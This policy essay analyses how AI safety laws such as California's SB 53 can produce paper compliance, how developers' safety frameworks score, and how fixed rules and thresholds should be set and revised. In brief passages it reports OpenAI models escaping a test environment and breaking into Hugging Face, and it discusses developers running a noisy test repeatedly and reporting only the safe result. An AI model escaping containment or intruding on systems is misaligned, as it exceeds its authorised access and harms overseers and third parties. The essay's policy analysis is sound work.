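Critics often say that process duties produce documents, not safety. A company that has to plan for a danger may do as little analysis as it can, or write a good plan and then ignore it. To work out what a regulator should enforce, Coglianese and Lazer modelled the incentives behind both failures.

### What makes a company plan and follow through

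In the model, a company first decides whether to plan. Planning shows it what the necessary measures would cost or save, and it then decides whether to carry them out. Four amounts determine what it does:

- *Cp* is the cost of planning.
- *M* is what the company itself gains or loses by carrying out the plan. It doesn't know *M* until it has planned, so it starts from an estimate, *E(M)*.
- *P1* is the penalty it can expect for not planning.
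- *P2* is the penalty it can expect for planning but not following through.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the company is caught and has to pay it. If the fine is $1 million and that chance is one in five, the expected penalty is $200,000.

A company carries out its safety plan if doing so costs less than the penalty for not following through. It makes a plan in the first place if the plan's expected benefit, minus the cost of planning, is better for the company than paying the penalty for having no plan. What the regulator has to enforce therefore depends on what the company would do without penalties.

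| | Planning looks worth its cost | Planning doesn't look worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| The plan turns out to benefit the company | Nothing | Planning |
| The plan turns out to cost the company money | Follow-through | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the bottom right cell is probably the most common. In their numerical example, planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a change that saves the company $1 million and a 10% chance of uncovering a measure that helps only the public and costs the company $2 million. If the regulator will force the company to take that measure, *E(M)* is 10% of $1 million minus 10% of $2 million, or a loss of $100,000. The table adds a planning cost of $50,000 and penalties, all of them invented.

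| What the regulator enforces | Expected result of planning | Does the company plan? | What happens to the $2 million measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gain of $50,000 | Yes | The company finds it but doesn't take it |
| Planning only (*P1* = $200,000) | Gain of $50,000 | Yes | The company finds it but doesn't take it |
| Follow-through only (*P2* = $3 million) | Loss of $150,000 | No | The company never finds it |
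| Both | Loss of $150,000, against $200,000 for not planning | Yes | The company takes it |

The least obvious result, in the third row, is that a law requiring companies to follow their safety plans, but not to make any, can stop them from planning or encourage them to hide what they find. A regulator must therefore be able to judge both the planning and the follow-through. Companies will write whichever plan is cheapest to carry out if the regulator can't judge the planning, and they won't take costly measures if it can't check the follow-through.

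California's penalties may also be too small under this model. This company wouldn't spend $2 million to avoid SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, even if it was certain to be caught, unless the state could prove several violations. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so delaying a major AI model even briefly could cost it more than the fine. Bad publicity and lost customers would add to the penalty, perhaps by more than the fine.

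### Why a binding plan may be a vague one

The model leaves out a company's choice of how precisely to write its plan. A vague promise is hard to enforce, so *P2* for breaking one is close to zero regardless of the maximum fine. If plans are vague, a law that requires both planning and follow-through works much like one that requires only planning.

A law that only requires planning can still lead companies to act. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities under the Massachusetts toxic chemicals law reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, although the law didn't require it. But that law aimed at changes that would pay for themselves. Safeguards against biological weapons are less likely to, since they mostly protect people who aren't the developer's customers.

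Legislators can reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what a safety framework must cover at a minimum. SB 53 requires ten topics, and Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that its penalty also applies to failing to publish a compliant document. Omitting capability thresholds would therefore itself violate the law, but a framework that discussed them without saying anything specific might still comply.

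The FDA publishes detailed but non-binding guides for food companies. A company that uses controls other than those in the guides has to show scientifically that they work. California could similarly publish a model answer for each of its ten topics and ask developers to justify any departure. Companies might come to treat the guidance as binding, as Coglianese and Lazer warn, but they could no longer leave a topic vague without explaining why.

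Penalising weak plans goes further, but someone has to decide which plans are weak. Canada requires fish processors to get their plans approved before using them, while the FDA, which has fewer resources, checks plans only after companies have started using them. Coglianese and Lazer recommend that regulators get involved early when it is hard to define a good plan in advance and companies are likely to treat planning as paperwork. Both are true of frontier AI, and there are few enough developers for a regulator to review every plan. But if the regulator approves a weak plan, the developer could later use that approval as a defence.

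Karnofsky relies on public comparison to improve risk reports. This kind of pressure takes fewer resources to apply, but it works only if people read the reports and companies care what those readers think.

### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how courts and regulators can come to accept documents in place of results. In a 1992 article, she studied how American employers had responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination without defining it precisely, emphasized procedures over results, and gave the government weak enforcement powers. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures. These made them look committed to the law, but managers could still hire and promote much as before.

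Edelman's later work examined how courts treated these structures. As the structures spread, personnel managers and lawyers came to present them as the normal way to comply. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, sometimes without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them. In 2011 she and her colleagues published an analysis of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, which found that judges' deference to these structures had increased over time.

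Safety frameworks have followed part of this path. Companies wrote them first, and legislators then required them by law. The harm they address is also hard to observe, so a judge in a negligence suit against a developer might accept a detailed framework and a clean audit as proof of reasonable care. There are too few AI cases to show whether judges will do this.

Some visible structures do change what organizations do, however. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces and found that the share of women and Black people in management rose most where employers had made particular staff responsible for it. Diversity training had little effect. A developer that gives a named executive the authority to stop a release has therefore probably done more to carry out its safety framework than one that trains all its staff in it.

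Organizations can also comply with a fixed rule without serving its purpose. England once required hospital emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours of arrival. To meet the target, some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of dealing with them in time, which left the patients no better off.

Box-ticking under a fixed rule and paper compliance with a process duty need different remedies. In the hospital case, the fault was in the rule. It affected every hospital in the same way, outsiders could see it by comparing the target with what patients experienced, and officials could correct it by starting the clock earlier. In paper compliance, the requirement may address the right danger, but the company hasn't done the work. The fault is hidden inside the company and may differ from one company to the next. Rewriting the law won't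 correct it unless somebody also examines what the company does.

### What developers' frameworks commit them to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done for the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how much developers had promised. It assessed the 12 frameworks that companies published after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept.

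A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledged it, and 100% if it made an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fell into four groups, which counted equally. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, and two colleagues then checked all the scores for consistency.

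| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best existing provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came just behind Anthropic with 33%. The Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon and Microsoft 18% each, NVIDIA and xAI 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

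The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI risk management is much younger than the industries that supplied the criteria. The last column of the table uses a fairer standard, the best provision any company had already adopted on each criterion. A company that matched all of these provisions would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where immature science does little to explain low scores. Appointing an executive responsible for risk requires no new research, yet the median score for doing so was 0%. Seven of the 12 companies also scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

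Many of the important promises were vague. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for improving companies' own risk management than for holding them to account.

The scores measure how much an outsider could hold each company to, which a law such as SB 53 depends on. They don't directly measure how companies behave. A careless company that promised a great deal could score better than a careful one with a short framework. A company could also earn credit for setting capability thresholds that were far too high.

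They are also going out of date. They cover a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI published a new framework for regulators in May. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. A later outside review, covered in NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

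### Promises kept and missed

Six companies that had agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, still had not done so when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. xAI published a framework that committed it to sharing its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August 2025.

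OpenAI's record is more mixed. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time applied the safeguards its Preparedness Framework requires for "High" cyber capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. It therefore chose the more cautious reading of its own rule, much as Anthropic had when it activated its safeguards against biological weapons.

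The same release led the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, to complain that OpenAI had broken its promises. It said the framework also requires safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research when the model's cyber risk is high, and it found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. A company isn't tightly bound by a commitment if it can wait until the commitment applies to clarify what it means.

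The next complaint concerned a much more precise promise. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company said it would assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a risk tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times.

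OpenAI says it is confident it has complied. It published evaluations of these models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says the framework includes no assessment of loss of control. The omission matters because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment. OpenAI may have kept its promise to assess each model if it assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 would still require it to publish a summary of any catastrophic risk assessments.

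This dispute shows that a precise promise is easier for outsiders to check, which also exposes the company to more criticism. The Midas Project only had to look for four categories and a number from one to three, so it didn't need access to OpenAI's systems or expertise in machine learning. It would have had much less to complain about if OpenAI's framework had been vaguer.

### Enforcement in California

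Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law does let employees who blow the whistle recover their legal fees if they win in court, according to the National Law Review.

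California's main case against a frontier developer began with a public incident. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the state subpoenaed OpenAI for information in late September.

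California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit as targeting both deceptive safety claims and dangerous conduct. Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community, and a state could bring it even without an AI law.

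If California proves its case, developers will have a stronger reason to make their practices match their public statements. But the suit is only weeks old, and it followed a hack that SB 53 didn't cover, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill Governor Newsom had vetoed, calls this a mistake.

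In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also protect the company's lead by hindering its competitors. A tougher law would be more useful if the state also had staff to compare developers' frameworks with their conduct before an incident occurs. These checks would make detection more likely, which would raise *P2* in the model without changing the maximum fine.

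### How companies could learn to pass a review

Making requirements more precise and checks more regular, the obvious remedies for paper compliance, may create a different problem. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) argues that people can learn from standardised review how to get harmful decisions approved. The paper is about governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. Such a government needs stable criteria, repeatable checks and good records so that courts and other overseers can review what it does. These also make blatant abuse easier to detect. But a later government with worse intentions can study the criteria it inherits. It can propose a decision, see whether the review flags it, and revise it until it passes. Each final decision complies with the procedure, although together they may defeat the purpose of the law.

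Peterson models this as a search. If each attempt has a chance *p* of passing the review and doing lasting harm, the chance of at least one success after *M* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 18% after twenty attempts and 87% after twenty attempts at each of ten separate decision points. Standardisation raises *p* because what an official learns from one attempt is more useful in the next.

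The first steps towards standardisation usually reduce the overall risk because they expose obvious violations. In the model, later steps deter less and less abuse while making it easier to learn how the review works, so beyond some point more standardisation can increase the risk. Peterson separates two changes that reforms often combine. Making records easier for overseers to inspect always helps in the model, but making approval criteria more predictable helps people trying to get around them. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions, and the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

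This applies to AI companies only by analogy, but a developer also faces the same tests and report format repeatedly. Suppose a test is so noisy that a model right at a capability threshold has an even chance of scoring below it each time. If the developer runs the test five times, there is a 97% chance that at least one result will look safe. A risk report that included only that result would be accurate and complete on its face. This could happen without anyone lying, because staff might sincerely believe that the earlier runs had technical faults.

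The safeguards Peterson recommends also apply to AI. Limiting the number of attempts would mean requiring developers to report every run of a test, including discarded ones. Separating reviewers from the people who use their feedback would mean letting outside evaluators keep some test questions secret and change them between models. Faster challenge and reversal would require giving someone the power to restrict a model soon after release if its behavior didn't match its documentation.

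## Which requirements should be fixed rules, and how should rules be revised?

Several remedies for paper compliance are fixed rules. If a law requires a developer to report every run of a safety test, the developer has nothing to decide, and anyone with access to the logs can check the count. Nobody has to trust the developer's judgement, which is a good reason to use fixed rules wherever lawmakers know enough to write them.

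### The case for fixed rules

A fixed rule gives legal certainty. A developer planning a training run a year ahead can read what it will have to do, and Schuett and colleagues point out that this can encourage long-term investment. Certainty also helps safety staff, who can point to a sentence in the law instead of arguing with managers about what is reasonable. But more rules don't always mean more certainty. A company may spend as much working through a long list of technical requirements as interpreting one sensible principle.

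Rules also treat companies alike, at least formally. Under a broad principle, a regulator can demand more from a company with a bad record, which is often sensible, but it can also favour a company it likes or punish one that has annoyed the government. Such bias is a bigger danger in frontier AI than in food safety, because officials who deal with only a handful of developers will get to know their executives. Rules make responsibility clearer too. If every company obeys a rule and the harm happens anyway, the people who wrote the rule got it wrong, whereas under a principle the regulator and the company can each blame the other's interpretation.

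Fixed rules usually cost less to enforce, since an inspector only has to compare conduct with the text. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out its risk tiers just by reading public documents. But companies can cheat on a rule that is easy to check. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it.

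Fixed rules also help by settling the question early. Once a model is finished, every week of delay costs money, competitors may be about to release their own, and the people deciding have often worked on the model for months. A rule written a year earlier applies even when the timing is inconvenient. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying even though its own analysts expected more fatal crashes. If a rule had required the agency to ground any aircraft with such a forecast, its managers would have found it much harder to let the 737 MAX keep flying.

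People may then face pressure to decide that the rule's trigger has not occurred. Anthropic's commitment to pause, since abandoned, gave its staff a reason to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. A rule therefore resists pressure best when outsiders can see whether its trigger has occurred, as they can with a missed date or a missing report.

Finally, a rule that binds every competitor can make safeguards affordable. As an invented example, suppose two developers each expect to earn 10 from a new model. Delaying the release to finish the safeguards costs a developer 2, and a developer that delays alone loses another 4 in sales to its competitor. Each developer's delay also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 1.5 to each company.

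| | B delays | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 11 each | A gets 5.5, B gets 15.5 |
| A releases at once | A gets 15.5, B gets 5.5 | 10 each |

A earns more by releasing at once whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release at once and get 10 each, although they would get 11 each if both delayed. A law that requires the delay gives them 11. A process duty may not do so if it lets each company decide when its own safeguards are finished, because each has a reason to declare them finished too soon. The law works only among the companies it binds, so a developer in a country without such a law could still take the sales.

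### How specific should a requirement be?

All these advantages depend on the rule having the right content. Schuett and colleagues propose a method for deciding how specific each requirement should be, instead of choosing between rules and principles for a whole law.

They first ask what is the most specific the requirement should be. The answer depends on whether experts understand the risk, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and how far companies' interests differ from the public's. A rule can be very precise when the risk is well understood and has a known remedy. For example, American biosafety guidance for laboratories, on which Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels, covers where to put handwashing sinks.

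They then ask who should supply the detail: the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical standards. It should be whichever one has the necessary knowledge, can update the text quickly enough and wants what the public wants. Regulators should be wary of delegating to a standards body that they can't supervise, especially if companies dominate it. EU law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard, so whoever writes the standard largely decides what compliance means.

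Schuett and colleagues applied the method to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. The table shows three of them.

| Practice | What people know about it | Who knows most | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | The useful categories of information are fairly clear, and many developers already publish some of it | Regulators, who collect information routinely | Quite specific rules, which regulators can write themselves |
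| Protecting models from theft | Ordinary cybersecurity is mature, but attacks specific to AI are less well understood | National security agencies, some of whose knowledge is secret | Moderately specific requirements that draw on those agencies' expertise |
| Setting capability thresholds and matching safeguards | Experts disagree widely about which safeguards suit which abilities | Developers | A broad duty to have such a policy, under close supervision |

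Reporting is the easiest case because all the answers favor a specific rule. Regulators know what to ask for, and companies that want to protect their secrets have a reason to say as little as possible if the law is vague. For capability thresholds, the answers conflict. Developers' incentives favor a specific rule, but nobody knows enough to write one. The framework provides no way to weigh one answer against another, and Schuett and colleagues admit that it is a "rather coarse tool". They give priority to the lack of knowledge and rely on supervision to deal with the incentives.

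The recommendation on thresholds is reasonable, but it treats the use of thresholds as a single requirement. Even without knowing the right threshold, lawmakers can require a developer to have one, publish it before releasing a model, let outsiders run the tests, and notify the regulator before weakening it. The same approach works for most process duties. Rules on deadlines, record preservation, evaluator access and whistleblower protection can be fixed now because they don't depend on unsolved questions about what makes a model safe, whereas the choice of tests and safeguards mostly does.

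Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more rule-based as companies learn which practices work and regulators hire people who can judge them. Turning those practices into rules would then sacrifice less flexibility and make enforcement easier. This shift has begun since they wrote in 2024. The EU's Code of Practice now names four risks that developers must examine, and American states have set deadlines for reporting incidents.

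The trend can also reverse. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules, but these failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and critics also considered them too burdensome. The regulator moved towards principles from the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues note that, unlike in AI, the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the military had developed the technology.

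### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers, and lawmakers have mostly done this by setting a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶, more than any existing model had used, and California later adopted the same number. Such a threshold has many of the virtues of a good rule, since a developer can calculate the figure before training begins and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the time they ran.

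But computing power is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a worse one every year. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computing power used to train AI models grew by a factor of four to five a year on average between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow tenfold in about a year and a half, the same factor that separates the European and American thresholds. A threshold equal to the largest run when a law passed would be only about 1 or 2% of the largest run three years later. By then, a law meant for a few frontier developers might cover many companies well behind them.

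Meanwhile, developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, then after three years a model as capable as one that once took 10²⁶ operations would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵, well below California's threshold. A single threshold can therefore cover harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

This error is tolerable if the threshold only determines who must assess and report risks. If the law covers a developer unnecessarily, the developer loses some staff time. The EU also lets a developer argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model that does, even if it is below the threshold. The same error would do far more damage in a law that banned all training above 10²⁶ operations, because the ban would stop harmless projects while allowing a more efficient developer to build a dangerous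 model legally.

### Limits on capability

A limit on ability itself would avoid these problems if someone could measure ability reliably. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

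*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports a proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Proponents argue that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost".

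The proposal resembles the pause commitment that Anthropic gave up, except that it would bind every developer that agreed to it. As Constantin notes, it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a fair criticism of the current text. A later agreement could fill the gaps, but the yardstick is a harder problem.

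A language model predicts text one fragment at a time, assigning a probability *p* to the fragment that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a test text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Better predictors score lower on both. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a private sample of OpenAI's own code, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that GPT-3.5 was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations.

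Unlike computing power, perplexity reflects efficiency gains in this first stage of training, which is a clear advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers it for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure for slowing development.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. Developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train or test. A cap would also encourage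 them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

The figures that oaoage reproduces from Kaplan's reply support the first objection. They compare four OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
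| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, although o1 is much more capable by this index. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's record supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have prevented very little of what OpenAI achieved in that time.

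A cap could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If the best private models behaved the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they would, especially once a cap gave developers a reason to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

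Developers could also game the number easily. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 20. If its developer divides the passage into 25 fragments, the average loss is 0.8, but if it uses 20 longer fragments, the average is 1.0. The developer could therefore comply with a limit of 0.9 just by changing how it divides the text, without making the model any less capable. Measuring the loss per character would prevent this trick, but it wouldn't help with the choice of test text, since each company uses its own private code. Kaplan points out that the companies' numbers therefore aren't comparable, so a "common" limit of 0.7 would mean something different at each company.

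The number could also go out of date quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit 0.05 below the latest model's loss would have lasted more than two years at the old rate but would last only about four months at the new one. Negotiators might need longer than that to agree on the next limit.

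According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Gaming all of them would be harder than gaming one, but developers and regulators would have more to argue about when the measures disagreed. One solution would be to require an outside review as soon as a model passed the limit on any measure. An independent body would hold the test material, and the reviewers would decide what the result meant. This would keep the trigger fixed without relying on a single number to show whether a model was safe.

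### How to change a rule

Even a well-chosen number goes out of date, so a law with fixed rules needs a way to change them. Lawmakers have several options, which differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Mechanism | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | Someone must examine the rule by a set date and recommend changes | The old rule stays |
| Expiry clause | The rule ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The rule disappears |
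| Delegated amendment | The legislature lets a regulator change certain details | The old details stay |
| Code or technical standard | The law states a general duty, and another body writes and updates the detail | Companies have a duty but no agreed way to meet it |
| Trial regime | Selected companies test a product or a rule under supervision for a limited time | The trial ends and the ordinary rules apply |
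| Incident trigger | A specified kind of incident obliges someone to review the rule | Depends on whether the review has a deadline |

Expiry clauses favour whoever wants the rule to end. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, so its opponents needed only to prevent a vote. An expiry clause suits an experimental rule that may turn out to be useless, but it is a poor choice for a safeguard against catastrophe, because a deadlocked legislature would let it lapse without deciding to.

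Trial regimes suit products whose faults show up quickly and do limited damage. A supervised trial of hiring software could reveal within months whether the software treats women unfairly, but a trial couldn't safely establish whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Kolt and colleagues compared how four AI governance frameworks can change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary risk management framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews with public input. China described its 2023 rules on generative AI as interim, and Kolt and colleagues thought a draft AI law, first circulated in March 2024, would probably replace them. The 2023 US executive order on AI left much to federal agencies, and any president could amend or revoke it. The EU's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but the Commission can change some important parts through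 delegated acts, standards and the Code of Practice.

A rule that one person can update quickly can also be abolished quickly by that person's successor. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, 15 months after President Biden signed it, so its compute threshold ended before it became outdated.

SB 53 provides for a slower kind of revision. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that let a company know early whether the Act covers it, and that outsiders can verify. These are good criteria for any fixed rule, and a rule based on perplexity on a private test set would fail the last one. The Department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would still have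 to pass a new law, which the governor could veto.

The annual review also leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which has already proved too narrow to cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of reported incidents, but that summary can't show which incidents the law missed.

### Europe's delayed timetable

In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich argue for revising rules frequently. They reject the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate AI and must either act in ignorance or wait too long. They write that officials in the early days of steam trains feared passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and paid too little attention to exploding boilers. Because lawmakers may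 be making similar mistakes about AI, they argue, lawmakers should expect to correct their rules and should collect evidence to guide those corrections throughout a law's life. Regulators should also examine and improve how they learn.

This is sensible advice, and a good response to people who treat every amendment as a defeat. But it leaves open what evidence should lead to a change and how to tell learning from yielding to pressure. The two writers deliberately set the politics aside, but Europe's attempt to revise the AI Act shows why politics matters.

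The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have delayed the duties for high-risk systems until the Commission confirmed that the supporting standards were ready. Companies would then have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring, and twelve months for AI built into regulated products. Even if the standards were never ready, the duties would have begun in December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second.

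The Commission had a real reason to delay, because companies would otherwise have had to comply without agreed technical methods, but it was also under pressure. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed the EU to loosen its rules for large American AI companies. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had also publicly asked for a two-year pause. Groups that had campaigned for the Act, such as Access Now and European Digital Rights, warned that the changes could undo protections they had won.

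Evidence and lobbying both seem to have influenced the changes, and comparing each change with its stated reason helps to separate the two. Missing standards can justify postponing duties that depend on them. But the same package would also have replaced companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI with a duty on governments to encourage such training, and missing standards don't explain that change because the companies' duty wasn't waiting on any technical standard.

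The delay also wasn't regulatory learning in the sense that Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser intend. The high-risk duties hadn't begun, so nobody had evidence about whether they reduced harm or what they cost in practice. The Commission had learned only that its timetable was unrealistic, which is a better reason to change the dates than to change the duties.

The proposed start dates link a duty to the readiness of its standards, which usefully avoids asking companies to do something nobody has explained. But this also gives companies on the standards committees a reason to work slowly, because each month of delay is another month without the duty. The final dates limit how much they can gain by delaying. A lawmaker who postpones a rule until some condition is met should therefore always include a date on which it takes effect regardless.

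### Preventing changes that only loosen the rules

Pressure to weaken a rule is usually more constant than pressure to strengthen it. Companies bear the cost of a rule every day and can pay people to argue against it, while the people it protects may never know they were in danger. New York removed its prohibition on unreasonably risky releases before the law took effect. By contrast, Britain reformed offshore safety only after the Piper Alpha disaster, and Congress tightened aircraft certification only after the 737 MAX crashes.

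One way to correct this is to make weakening a rule harder than strengthening it. The AI Act does this for its list of high-risk uses. The Commission can remove a use from the list only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. To add a use within the areas the Act already covers, the Commission must show that its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. But these conditions bind only the Commission, so legislators can still amend the list without meeting them.

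Lawmakers should be able to loosen a rule when they have evidence that it isn't needed. Some rules turn out to be useless, as critics of early nuclear regulation complained, and staff who spend time following them have less time for real dangers. Lawmakers should have to publish their evidence, along with a record of who asked for the change.

It would also help to decide in advance what evidence would justify tightening or loosening a rule. None of the four frameworks that Kolt and colleagues examined does this. A law with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations could require a review if government testers found dangerous abilities in a model below the threshold, or if two years of tests found none in models just above it. The evidence should trigger a review but not determine its outcome, so that regulators can respond to the unexpected.

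The reviewer needs a deadline and some independence from both the regulator and the industry. California could give the Department of Technology 90 days after any serious AI incident to report whether SB 53 had covered it and, if not, whether it should have. The legislature would have to vote on the recommendation by a set date, so that it couldn't reject a stricter definition by doing nothing. Under this procedure, the break-in at Hugging Face would have led within three months to a public recommendation on SB 53's definition of an incident.
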